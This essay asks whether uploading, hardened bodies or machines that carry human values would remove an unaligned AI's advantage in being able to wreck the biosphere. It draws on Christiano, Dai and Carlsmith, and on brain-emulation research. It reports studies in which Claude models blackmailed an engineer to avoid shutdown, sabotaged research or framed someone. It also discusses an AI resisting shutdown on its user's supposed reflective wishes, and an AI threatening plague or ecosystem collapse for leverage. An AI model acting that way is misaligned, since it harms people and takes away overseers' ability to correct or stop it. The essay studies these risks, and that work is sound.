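# Would digital minds or hardened human bodies remove the habitat asymmetry between humans and AI?

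## What is the habitat asymmetry, and what does it put at risk?

The habitat asymmetry is the advantage one side has in a conflict when it can destroy or threaten the biosphere without losing what it needs or values, and its opponent cannot. The biosphere here means Earth's living systems together with the air, water, soil and climate that they and humans need. Computers do not depend on it in the way humans do. A data centre needs electricity, cooling and spare parts, and could keep running for some time after every plant had died. The usual candidate for holding this advantage is an unaligned AI, an AI system pursuing goals that its developers or users did not intend. Its opponent is the aligned side, made up of humans and the AI systems that act for them.

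Some possible technologies might remove this advantage. Uploading would reproduce the causal workings of a particular human brain in a computer model, so that the person carries on as software. People with hardened bodies would still be biological but would depend less on the biosphere, through biological changes, implants, shelters or artificial life support. A machine embodiment of human values would be an AI that has goals expressing what humans care about and can pursue them without consulting a living human. Whether any of these would help depends on what the advantage consists of, a question that first came up as a side issue in an argument about shares of power.

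### The strategy-stealing assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano supposed that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. One might then hope that, on average, at least 99% of the universe's resources would end up serving things that humans like. This hope rests on the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide how to use later. Humans need this flexibility because they do not yet know what they want in the long run, whereas an AI built to make paperclips (the stock example of a goal that leaves no room for people) already has its long-run goal.

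The assumption looks reasonable for ordinary ways of gaining power. If an unaligned AI makes money by trading shares, an aligned AI can trade in the same way and pay the profits into a different account. When Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI risk, asked how the copying would work, Christiano replied that the aligned AI uses whatever procedure its rival would have used to find a good plan, rather than watching the rival and imitating it.

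The mathematics comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In these games, each of n players chooses an action, and player i receives a share sᵢ of a fixed total. No share is negative, and the shares add up to 1. The games are symmetric, meaning that if the players trade places, their shares trade places with them. Taylor proves that, given everyone else's policies, a coalition of at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the expected shares, for any whole number k above 1.

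In the proof, the large coalition splits into k − 1 blocs, each as big as the opposing minority, and any players left over do as they please. Each bloc picks its actions independently, using the same probabilities as the minority. Since the game is symmetric, each bloc has the same expectation as the minority. These k equal expectations cannot add up to more than 1, so the minority gets at most 1/k. With k = 100, the minority gets at most 1% and the majority at least 99%.

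Taylor acknowledged that the real world differs from this game. The majority has to know something about the minority's policy to copy it. How a player can gain resources also depends on its position, so "do what they do" may have no clear meaning for a player in a different one. The habitat asymmetry also conflicts with the assumption that "the game is symmetric". Suppose one move in the game is to ruin the world's harvests. If the AI and a bloc of humans swapped places, their outcomes would not swap, because the humans would starve no matter who made the move. The assumption of a fixed total also fails, because when people die in a famine, no other player receives the lives they lost.

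The 1%/99% example also takes for granted that humans have AI systems that work for them. Christiano ranks the failure to build such systems as the most important way for the assumption to break. In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah agreed that a united side with 99% of resources and aligned AI would probably keep its share, but was unsure how the world would reach that position, since Shah usually worries about scenarios in which alignment fails. One possible path, Shah wrote, was that the world mostly solved alignment but a few unaligned systems still appeared, through accident or malice. The habitat asymmetry matters most in that world, because humans with plenty of capable AI on their side may have few weaknesses left besides their need for a living planet, whereas humans with none have already lost for other reasons.

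### Human fragility

Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail, and the fourth is "human fragility". An AI aligned with humans has reason to keep them alive, both because people prefer being alive and because they may need to survive to work out what they want and tell the AI. An AI that values only paperclips has neither reason, so it could gain ground by threatening to release an engineered plague or by wrecking the ecosystems that people rely on.

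If one of the 99 human blocs retaliated with an engineered plague of its own, the plague would kill its members and those of the other 98 blocs but leave the AI unharmed. Burning the forests would also hurt the humans and not the AI. To hurt the AI, the bloc would have to attack something the AI needs, such as power stations or chip factories, which have different defences. Christiano grants that the asymmetry might even run the other way, since values embodied in machines rely on complex infrastructure, which could be a worse liability than relying on ecosystems. It is therefore fairly safe to say that an asymmetry exists, but its size and, to some extent, its direction depend on what machines need.

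The asymmetry most obviously puts human lives at risk, but an attacker who only wants influence may not need to kill anyone. Christiano's list also includes what he calls value-sensitive bargaining. In his example, 1% of agents threaten to destroy everything unless they get half of the future, and the other 99% can't make the same threat. If the threat works, everyone survives, but the majority loses almost half of the future.

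Wei Dai later argued that strategy-stealing fails even for consequentialists, agents who judge an act only by its outcome. In Dai's example, two players take turns with a button that gives whoever presses it a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both. The cautious player values its own victory at 3, its rival's at 2 and mutual ruin at 0, while the rival cares only about its own victory. The rival would press the button if it got a turn, so waiting is worth 1.2 to the cautious player. Pressing first is worth 1.8 and surrendering at once is worth 2, so the cautious player does best to surrender.

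The cautious player in that game loses because it minds mutual ruin and the other player does not, even though neither makes a mistake and nobody presses the button. An AI with the habitat asymmetry would be in a stronger position than Dai's reckless player, who gains nothing from mutual ruin. The AI could wreck the biosphere and still have its machines, resources and goal.

Christiano's own conclusion is milder. He writes that strategy-stealing "isn't really true", but he considers it a good enough approximation that people can basically act as if it were true and then study how it might fail. He gives two reasons. First, a large majority can stop a minority's bad behaviour instead of copying it. Second, what people want in the short term, including staying alive, seems to him mostly compatible with defending themselves and gathering resources, though he is not confident about this. In the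 worst case, some humans could go into storage and AI could revive them later. He thinks this would work but that most people would hate a world that required it, and he expects that it will almost certainly never be necessary.

Dai and Christiano disagree less than they first seem to. Dai argues that once the parties stop competing over a fixed total, nothing guarantees the majority its share. Christiano makes a judgement about how large an advantage the reckless player has, which can be small even if Dai is right. For the biosphere, the size of that advantage depends on whether the majority can stop the minority in time. This is hard because the defenders of a habitat have to prevent every attack large enough to ruin it, whereas a trader who loses money to a cleverer rival can recover next year.

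Agreement between the parties may not solve the problem either. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, separated two problems in his July 2025 talk "Can goodness compete?". One is competition that leaves everyone worse off, such as an arms race in which all sides would prefer smaller arsenals. Coordination can in principle fix this, because everyone wants it fixed. The other is a failure of the strategy-stealing assumption, where one side has an inherent disadvantage even if no one is wasting anything, and the advantaged side has no reason of its own to accept limits. An AI indifferent to the biosphere belongs largely to the second kind. It loses nothing by ruining the planet, so others would have to offer it something to refrain or prevent it from acting.

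Preventing a dangerous competitor from ever arising, or from growing strong enough to matter, could require a degree of top-down control that Carlsmith finds frightening in itself. He mentions totalitarian versions, along with more ordinary problems like stagnation and incompetence. Avoiding such control is much of the appeal of uploading, hardened bodies and machine embodiment. If people needed the biosphere much less, or not at all, an attacker would gain less by attacking it, and the world might need less policing.

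### Actors, value source and protected people

"People need the biosphere" combines several things that may not always go together. Carlsmith's talk offers a way to tell them apart by distinguishing labour, the values that direct it, and the things those values are about. When a parent hires a security guard to watch over the children, the guard does the labour, the parent's care directs it, and the children are what the parent cares about. In today's economy, one person often fills all three roles by working, for his or her own reasons, for his or her own welfare, but the roles can be separate.

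Carlsmith uses the distinction to defend a limited optimism. He thinks that once AI can do everything people can, biological humans will be hopelessly uncompetitive at nearly all work, but that human values might still be competitive if highly competitive AI systems earned and fought on their behalf. He calls this picture weird and open to question in many ways. He also notes at least one remaining weakness, which is that anyone acting on good values may have to protect "the frail biological humans", a vulnerability that a rival without that duty wouldn't have.

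In a conflict over the biosphere, the distinction gives three roles on the aligned side. The actors do the work and the fighting. The value source is whoever's wishes determine the goals. The protected people are those whose survival is one of the goals.

Extending the guard example shows why the roles matter. Suppose a kidnapper threatens to fill the house with gas. The parent can give the guard a mask, or replace the guard with a robot that does not breathe. The parent can also move to another city and direct everything by telephone. These steps protect two of the three roles, the guard and the parent, but neither weakens the threat, because the children are still in the house.

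Christiano noticed part of this in a 2019 post, which says that it may be hard to separate humans as a "repository of values" from humans as "an object of preferences", and that this could make self-defence harder. In a comment on the post, Lukas Finnveden sorted most of the eleven failures into groups and ended up putting human fragility in two of them. One group covers cases where some goals make influence easier to gather, and fragility fits there because some values require living humans to say what the resources are for and others don't. The other covers cases where humans want things besides influence, and fragility fits there because humans want to stay alive. A remedy for the first problem can leave the second unsolved.

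The habitat asymmetry disappears only if, in each of the three roles, losing the biosphere harms the aligned side no more than it harms its opponent.

The test compares the damage to each side, so it does not require people to become invulnerable. If an attack on the biosphere would badly damage the attacker's own machines, the aligned side can also suffer some damage without being worse off than the attacker. Some attackers have no advantage to begin with. A human dictator who needs to eat and breathe, and has no refuge, would threaten his own habitat along with everyone else's.

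The word "all" in the test is also meant strictly, because an attacker, like the kidnapper, will choose whichever role is still exposed. But a technology that fails the test can still be worth having. If some fraction of humanity could survive a ruined biosphere, extinction would become less likely, even though the attacker could still threaten everyone else. Arguments that a technology reduces what the asymmetry can destroy are often mistaken for arguments that it removes the asymmetry.

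The table gives the roles that each technology could address in principle, supposing that it worked as its supporters hope.

| Route | Actors | Value source | Protected people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploading | Yes | Yes, if those whose wishes count are uploads | Only those who upload |
| Hardened bodies | In part | In part | In part, for those who have them |
| Machine embodiment of human values | Yes | Yes | No |

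The column for actors poses less difficulty than the other two, because ordinary AI systems working for humans could fill that role without any uploads or hardened soldiers. If Carlsmith is right about labour, they will fill most of it anyway. An aligned side whose factories and weapons run themselves already depends much less on human workers, and so on the food and air those workers need.

Machine embodiment looks strong in every column but the last. An AI that carries human values faithfully would still know what to do if the living humans were killed. But people value one another's survival, and an AI that shares this value suffers an enormous loss when they die. The more completely it cares about people, the more it will concede to save them, so copying human values more faithfully weakens its strategic position. A machine that felt no loss would escape this threat, but only by dropping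 one of the values it was meant to carry.

Uploading does better in principle, since it can move the protected people out of the attacker's reach. How much it helps depends on how many people upload and on whether an uploaded person counts as having survived, which philosophers dispute. Hardened bodies are the only route on the list that helps people who want to remain flesh and blood, but they protect only up to a point. A shelter stocked for two years is excellent protection against a bad season but close to useless against a century without harvests. The routes could also be combined, with machines as the actors, uploads or a faithful AI as the value source, and hardened bodies for everyone else. The test allows any such mixture, provided that no role stays exposed.

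### Five kinds of habitat loss

How much protection a given route offers depends on what happens to the planet. Christiano's two examples, plague and damaged ecosystems, do not exhaust the possibilities. In general terms there are five kinds of loss to consider:

- Engineered disease, meaning pathogens that somebody has designed to kill or disable people. The forests and fields may stay healthy, but shared air and the company of other people become dangerous, so the habitat closes to humans all the same.
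- Collapse of crops and ecosystems, in which food production fails, along with the soils, pollinators and fisheries that support it.
- Loss of sunlight, for instance from soot or dust high in the atmosphere. Plants stop growing and temperatures fall.
- Extreme heat or unbreathable air, which makes it deadly simply to be outdoors, even for someone with a full larder.
- Industrial use of the Earth's surface, where mines, factories and power plants take over the land and water on which people live.

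Disease and the collapse of harvests are well suited to threats because an attacker can prepare them and then hold back. Industrial use, by contrast, requires no hostility, and there may be no demand that people could meet to make it stop. An AI seeking energy might cover farmland with solar panels simply because panels capture far more of the light than crops do.

The five also call for different defences, so success against one is weak evidence about the rest. A sealed building with filtered air could keep out a virus for as long as supplies lasted. Without a source of food, the same building would only delay the effect of a failed harvest, and it would not stop a machine from taking the land under it. An upload cannot catch a human virus and does not eat, but its hardware needs land and power. Some kinds of loss would also harm the attacker, since a darkened sky cuts solar power as well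 as wheat harvests, and a hotter planet makes computers harder to cool. In those cases, the aligned side would need to hold out only as well as the attacking AI does.

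## Can machines hold human values without living humans to consult?

Machine embodiment would end the aligned side's dependence on the biosphere for its source of values only if a machine could know what people value without asking them. In his post on strategy-stealing, Christiano gives a reason to doubt this. He writes that "Do what this human wants" is a simple description of human values only "if you actually have the human in hand". While Anna is alive, an AI with the goal of doing what Anna wants doesn't need a theory of what that is. It can ask her, watch her reaction and try again. The instruction can be short because Anna's brain supplies the details, and if she dies, the AI has to get them from something else.

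Machines with no living humans to consult would be in a similar position to a solicitor whose client has died. The solicitor still has the will, the memories of people who knew the client, and perhaps a court's judgement about what the client would have wanted. AI designers have three comparable substitutes: values they write down and train into a machine, a learned model that predicts what particular people would say, and a process of idealised reflection that machines run on people's behalf.

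### What an AI loses when its humans die

Imagine an AI that gathers resources for a group of people and plans to ask them later how they want the resources used. An engineered plague then kills the whole group. At first the AI's work hardly changes. It can keep running factories and guarding power stations, because almost anything the group might have wanted would have required them.

An AI with no living humans to consult may face a choice that nobody foresaw, such as whether to save a forest or a city's archives. It may guess wrong about which matters more, and nobody would be left to object. People who use an AI now correct it all the time, often just by asking for something slightly different. Without those corrections, a misunderstanding that would once have lasted a day could last indefinitely.

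The group had also put off its largest decision, what to do with its fortune, and the AI now holds that fortune. The AI's goal, "what the group wants", could now refer to the members' last recorded wishes, to what they would say if they were alive, or to nothing at all, in which case the AI would have no reason to do anything.

An attacker can do similar damage without killing anyone. Christiano notes that if an AI's goal is "whatever Paul wants", someone can redirect the AI by changing what Paul wants. Paul could avoid this by talking to others only in tightly controlled settings, but he might not be willing to live that way. A substitute stored in machines would remove both weaknesses, but anyone who could alter the files would gain the same power over the AI.

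To cut the AI off completely, an attacker would have to reach everyone whose wishes count. A few survivors in a shelter could keep answering its questions. In Christiano's extreme case, the AI could store people and later revive them to answer. This source of values is therefore much easier to protect than humanity as a whole, but a dozen survivors would then decide what to do with everything that billions of people had left behind.

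### Writing values down and training them in

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, already tries to give a machine values through a written constitution. This document sets out how Claude should act and why, and Anthropic uses it in training. The result is both a text that anyone can read and a set of model weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which researchers can only partly interpret.

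Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested how far such training carries over to situations it does not cover. They put older Claude models into fictional dilemmas where they could blackmail an engineer to escape shutdown, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptation in very similar dilemmas only reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also reasoned about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and with 85 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of such examples it reached about 1%.

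The team then trained the model on conversations that looked much less like the test, in which a user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as the 85 million tokens of direct practice, and the model also did better on a broader set of checks. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution mixed with stories of AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of training on the constitution persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

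Teaching a model reasons seems to help it in unfamiliar situations more than examples alone do, which is encouraging for a machine that might have to act after its makers have died. Less encouragingly, models trained on the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what they themselves believe, and this gap remained even in the later Claude Opus 4.5. A model can evidently learn what the constitution contains without fully adopting it.

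Another difficulty is that some of the written values used in training still refer back to a living person. To produce their best examples of resisting temptation, Kutasov and colleagues used an instruction to object loudly to unjust rules but leave the final decision to humans, which is sensible while there are humans around to decide.

Lindsey (2026), who works on the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, was more pessimistic about training in general that December. *Interpretability team priorities update* says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results if advice and stories work better than most training does. But going from giving advice to refusing blackmail is a small change compared with going to a world without people.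 OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that developers cannot put a model in every possible environment, and treats how well their measurements carry over to unfamiliar ones as a central question for OpenAI's research.

Writing more down may not help much either. *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI models judge whether answers break particular rules. One answer encouraged a user to give melatonin to a ten-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule on regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but not when it checked a whole rulebook containing the same rule. Every model tested became less consistent as the rulebook grew, almost always by becoming more lenient. Clearer rules and further training of the judge helped, but a society that tried to write down everything it cared about would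 still end up with a very long rulebook.

Developers can correct written values by revising the text and training the model again. If the developers were dead, other AI systems would have to do this. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and had them reduce ten known faults in AI models, including deception and flattery. The best automated methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours, and starting from human ideas did not improve the automated methods. Public benchmarks determined what counted as a fault, so the experiments show that machines can bring a model closer to a given standard, which is easier than noticing that the standard itself is mistaken.

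### Predicting what a person would say

Designers could also train a network to answer as Anna would. Nobody would have to write down her values, and the network could answer questions she had never considered. The designers would be storing a model of Anna, which she could correct while she lived by comparing its answers with her own. After her death, nobody could check it this way, and it would be least reliable in the situations that differed most from anything in her life.

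Cole Wyeth takes this idea furthest in the essay *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, which argues that aligning an AI with someone may amount to copying that person. Wyeth suspects that human values are about as complex as the mind that holds them, so "you pretty much have to execute the human's mind" to work them out exactly. People also care especially about themselves and those close to them, which makes their values even harder to describe briefly. Wyeth sees a decent chance that nearly anyone's perfectly aligned successor would have to be an emulation of them.

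This is close to Christiano's point about having the human in hand. Wyeth grants that a pointer to a person, such as "do what Anna wants", is probably much simpler than a model of her, but thinks the pointer would be very hard to build, whereas a designer could build the model by training a network to imitate her. A good imitation doesn't have to be an emulation, which must reproduce the brain's inner causal workings. If Wyeth is right, uploading and machine embodiment are much less separate than they look.

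Wei Dai replied that the argument depends on a disputed question in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about and whether they can be true. There may be facts about how to turn someone's muddled feelings, drives and intuitions into definite preferences. If so, a machine that knew those facts could do the conversion without emulating the person's mind. It might do better than an emulation, since the emulated person might lack the ability or interest to work the facts out. If there are no such facts, Anna can only think until she makes up her mind, and only Anna or a copy of her can do that. Wyeth leans towards thinking there are none. Dai asked whether it was acceptable to base a safety plan on an assumption that philosophers are unlikely to settle in time.

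Wyeth answered that the plan did not need the assumption, because it would be enough for some uploads to work out what they wanted, and people could choose the first uploads for their philosophical competence. Dai objected that such a group would not represent humanity and would, for example, contain far too many atheists. Dai also doubted that a model trained to imitate someone would stay accurate in circumstances unlike its training, a well-known weakness of machine learning. Wyeth agreed that this problem was hard but thought progress was rapid.

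Dai's doubt about accuracy matters more here than the metaethics. Anna's recorded answers come from a world full of other people, but her model would have to predict what she would want once they had all died, which she might not know herself.

### Working out what people would want on reflection

Even a perfect copy of Anna's answers would include her mistakes. In idealised reflection, machines try to remove them by working out what she would want if she had more time, better information and good advice. They would need a description of Anna to start from and a procedure for improving on her first answers. After her death, nobody outside the procedure could tell whether it had gone wrong.

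Dai and Christiano argued about such reflection in the comments on the 2019 post, with living users in mind. Dai worried that an AI that defers to its user inherits the user's errors. Someone playing chess against a superhuman AI may see that the opponent is gaining better positions but not know how to respond, except by letting another AI choose every move. Similarly, Dai argued, an AI that serves people's short-term preferences will struggle against one that plans directly for the long term.

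Christiano replied that by a short-term preference he meant something more like "make me money, and make sure that I stay in control of it" than "Start a car company", which the user might be wrong about. He also meant preferences on reflection, which are what the user would want after careful thought and can differ from what the user says. If the user expected a rival's resources to prove more useful, the AI would serve the user better by gathering the same kind of resources.

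Dai worried that an AI that follows its user's preferences on reflection might conclude that the user would, on reflection, want it to keep running, and then resist being switched off. Such an AI would not be "corrigible", the word researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had used for an AI that cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down. Christiano accepted that the AI's behaviour would depend on those reflective preferences, and suggested that people might want to enforce corrigibility anyway, to be safe. Dai added that the AI might learn the wrong way to reflect, or start from a mistaken model of the user's mind. Christiano agreed that the AI would still have to be trying to do the right thing, and said this seemed the main way the plan could fail.

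Christiano's account suggests that an AI could gather and defend resources without further human input. He wrote that even if it understood nothing about its user, it should do no worse than an AI that looks for whatever helps with many different long-term goals.

Deciding what the resources are for is harder. Christiano thought it much better for an AI to get into a good position and "then ask the user later" than to estimate the user's values and optimise for the estimate. If the user is dead, the AI has to rely on an estimate, unless machines can do the reflecting. He regards idealised reflection as the best way people can hope to find to capture what someone really wants. But he allows that it might fail, for instance if the person would become selfish on reflection and oppose what they value now.

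The reflection could start from an AI model instead of a person. Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, compared what Claude 3 Opus and a median human would each want after idealised reflection. He called the choice close and said he would probably pick Claude, although he remained very worried about the alignment of future models. This is an informed guess about one model, since nobody has put either one through such a reflection.

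### Keeping values fixed, and correcting them

Whichever substitute people chose might have to last a very long time. Holden Karnofsky argued that advanced AI could produce societies that stay stable for billions of years, but he called this one of the weakest parts of his case in *Weak point in "most important century"*, on the blog Cold Takes, because no in-depth technical report supported it. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives a much fuller argument. It assumes artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

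Digital error correction could keep a description of someone's values intact for millions of years, and copies in many places would protect it from local accidents. A working AI could still drift away from the description, because it has to keep learning, which may change its values. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the original system, which might be an AI or a brain emulation, and starting a fresh copy for each important decision. An institution could brief several copies in different ways and let them debate, or take a majority vote among many systems. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that such an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

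The argument concerns what is feasible, and some of its conditions would be hard to meet in a conflict over the biosphere. Finnveden and colleagues suspect that people could solve alignment with enough time and effort, but do not estimate the chance that they will. For their longest time spans, they also assume an institution with no serious military or economic rival. An unaligned AI could be such a rival, and they think deliberate action is one of the few things that could destroy every copy.

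If such an institution worked, it might preserve values too faithfully. Christiano imagines a sixteenth-century noble who had very specific wishes for the future but no good way to make later generations carry them out. With the right machines, those wishes could still be in force today, including any that people now find appalling. Christiano is inclined to trust future generations partly because he thinks his own generation has improved on earlier ones. Error correction can't solve this problem because it treats moral improvements, like corrupted files, as departures from the original.

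Finnveden and colleagues recognise that stable institutions with badly chosen, inflexible values could be an existential risk. They also describe an institution whose values can change only when certain people decide to change them. This would allow moral correction, but only while those people were alive. If they were biological, this safeguard would make the institution depend on the biosphere again, which machine storage was supposed to avoid.

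While people are alive, many will not want machines to take over this role anyway. Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, rejected governance by AI and said that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, also dislikes letting AI take charge, but not building superintelligent AI is the only alternative he knows of that is not at least as bad.

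Machines could instead hold human values in reserve, like a will, and act on them only when nobody was left to consult. This would avoid giving AI authority in ordinary times, but the machines would need a reliable way to tell that everyone had died. An attacker who could cut off communications might trigger the handover while people were still alive.

### Which roles would this free?

If machines could hold human values well enough, they could keep acting after every human supervisor had died. Whether they could also do without living humans as a source of values depends on the decision. Rough values would probably be enough for defence, since most people would want the machines to keep the power on, stop the attacker and leave important choices open. Deciding what the long-term future should be for is harder, and the available answers rely on a copy of a person or on a procedure that no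 living person could check.

Freeing both roles would make killing everyone less useful to an unaligned AI, because it would still face the aligned side's machines, which would keep their resources and have goals to pursue with them. The unaligned AI could still gain leverage by threatening to kill everyone, because machines that held human values would want people to live.

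## How close is copying a human mind onto a computer?

An upload would be a working copy of a dead person's brain, so it would not have to guess what that person wanted. It might also protect the person from plague or famine. But nobody can yet faithfully emulate any animal, not even the roundworm *C. elegans*. The worm has 302 neurons, and biologists published their wiring in 1986.

### Emulation and simulation

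The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 distinction between simulating a brain and emulating one. A simulation gives the same outputs as the brain when it receives the same inputs, by whatever means. An emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs, down to some chosen level of biological detail.

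Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. If someone asked about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention, the model would probably make one up. An emulation would recall the memory or report that there wasn't one. A network that learns to answer as Anna would is a simulation in this sense.

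The phrase "digital twin" can obscure the difference between predicting a brain's activity and copying its wiring. In November 2026, Stanford University announced a project to build a digital twin of the human brain. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. Much of this will be functional MRI, which measures blood flow and oxygen and cannot pick out single neurons. The model may become good at predicting brain activity, but it won't reproduce the wiring of any person's brain.

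Emulation is partly a matter of degree. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on how accurate their wiring is, how many types of cell they include and whether their connections change with experience, among other things. They count a model as "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the neurons. Even a model that met their minimum standard could be a poor copy, since they treat accuracy as a separate measure.

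### Recording, mapping and running a brain

To build an emulation, researchers have to record what a living brain does, map its structure, and run a model of it in a real or virtual body that can sense and act.

Emulating a brain requires recordings of its activity because a wiring map doesn't show how each neuron behaves. When Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed the field in 2025, no method had captured single spikes, the electrical pulses that neurons send, from more than 90% of any organism's neurons at once. The best recordings covered about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half of a worm's neurons, and they were typically too slow to catch individual spikes. In mice, the limit was about a million neurons, or roughly 1% of the brain. Movement can make even small animals hard to record. Schons explains in the January 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer* that a crawling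 worm's head swings by nearly twice its own width every second, and that no current algorithm can follow the shapes its body makes.

Brain mapping has gone better. To make a connectome, a map of the connections between a brain's neurons, technicians preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The cost per reconstructed neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish.

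Mammal brains cost more to map because their neurons are bigger and have more branches. Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron. The largest piece of human brain mapped in this detail is about one cubic millimetre. When the 2025 report came out, people had fully proofread only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

Recording neural activity will probably continue to lag behind mapping brain structure. Researchers can take as long as they need to image dead tissue, but they have to record from a living animal, and no known method reaches every neuron of a large brain. For mice and humans, Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect researchers to infer how neurons behave from their structure and molecules. Nobody can do this reliably yet. They propose learning how in worms, fish and flies, where scientists can collect both recordings and maps from the same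 animal.

### Virtual flies

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly. The company's video shows a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, then walks on and eats.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how much of the virtual fly came from a real one. The measured part is the wiring of a fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Software inferred from microscope images which connections excite the next neuron and which inhibit it.

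Engineers supplied most of the rest. They modeled the neurons with a simplified equation that ignores their shapes. Real flies have more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the body, but Eon read out only a few and manually set how strongly each one affected turning or speed. Separate controllers, trained to imitate how real flies walk, moved the legs. The company also included a model of the fly's visual system, but calls it somewhat "decorative" because it barely changes what the simulated fly does. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

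The walking is therefore weak evidence that the simulated brain is accurate. Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington attached the worm's connectome to a virtual fly body and trained a network to link the two. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reported that this hybrid also walked. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, agreed that the company's fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

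The evidence is better for Eon's starting point, a brain model that Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. Троицкий вариант's *Муха на экране*, a Russian overview, traces the 91% accuracy often quoted for the virtual fly to that earlier work. Of 164 predictions that the researchers could check by experiment, 91% were correct. All of them concerned feeding and antennal grooming, so the figure is weak evidence about the rest of a fly's behaviour.

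In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) ran a test that could distinguish a good wiring diagram from a bad one. They built a network of 172,433 neurons from the brain and nerve cord of one female fly and put it in a virtual body without any training. The fly reached 95% of the odour sources in nine walled arenas. The team shuffled which neurons were connected, while keeping each neuron's number of connections and the balance of excitation and inhibition. With the shuffled network, the fly reached 18%. When they replayed the original fly's leg movements with its senses switched off, it reached 2%.

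The actual wiring clearly matters, then, though two hand-written rules still connected the network to the body. One rule used the difference in smell between left and right to calculate which way to turn. The connectome supplied the attraction or aversion, which decided whether the fly turned towards the smell or away from it.

The failures are just as informative for uploading. When the team tested the network outside the body, seven of 15 pathways with known functions worked as they do in real flies. The neuron that triggers an escape jump failed to activate the jump muscle's motor neuron, because in a living fly that signal depends on an electrical junction that the map doesn't include. In the fly's centre for learning about smells, 68% of one key class of cells responded to any odour, compared with 5 to 10% in real flies. The virtual fly could learn to avoid an odour, but it learned the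 same aversion when the punishment came without the odour. To fix this, the team had to cut one class of connections to 15% of the strength the map implied. A copied human mind with a similar fault might talk normally but learn the wrong lessons from its experiences.

Better maps will remove some of these faults. In September 2026 a consortium published a complete wiring map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, still joined at the neck. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* describes it as the largest whole-brain connectome so far, with 166,700 neurons. The researchers compared it with the female brain and found wiring differences in only 12% of the male's neurons, yet the two sexes behave very differently. Small differences in wiring can evidently have large effects on behavior, so an approximate copy of a person may not be good enough.

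Mapping the male fly took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, even with AI doing much of the tracing. At the same rate per neuron, mapping a human brain would take about 23 million years of labour.

### From mice to humans

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, roughly 500 times as many as a fruit fly. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, estimated in 2023 that mapping them all could take up to 17 years. It estimated that imaging would cost $200–300 million and proofreading another $7–21 billion.

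Schons now thinks the work could take about five years and cost $100 million, thanks to three advances. Expansion microscopy swells brain tissue to up to twenty times its normal size, which makes the connections visible under ordinary light microscopes. E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, has developed protein "barcodes" that give each neuron its own colour. PATHFINDER, an AI system from Google Research, cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80.

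Nobody has yet put a whole mouse brain through this process. Later in the same essay, Schons estimates that the first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, so $100 million seems optimistic. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported in March 2026 that Eon planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years, which is sooner than Schons's path would produce the connectome.

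Computers can already simulate a whole mouse cortex, though not as a copy of any particular mouse's. In November 2025, SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* described a model with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion connections, running on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Its builders used databases of cell types and connections because nobody had a complete map of a single mouse's brain.

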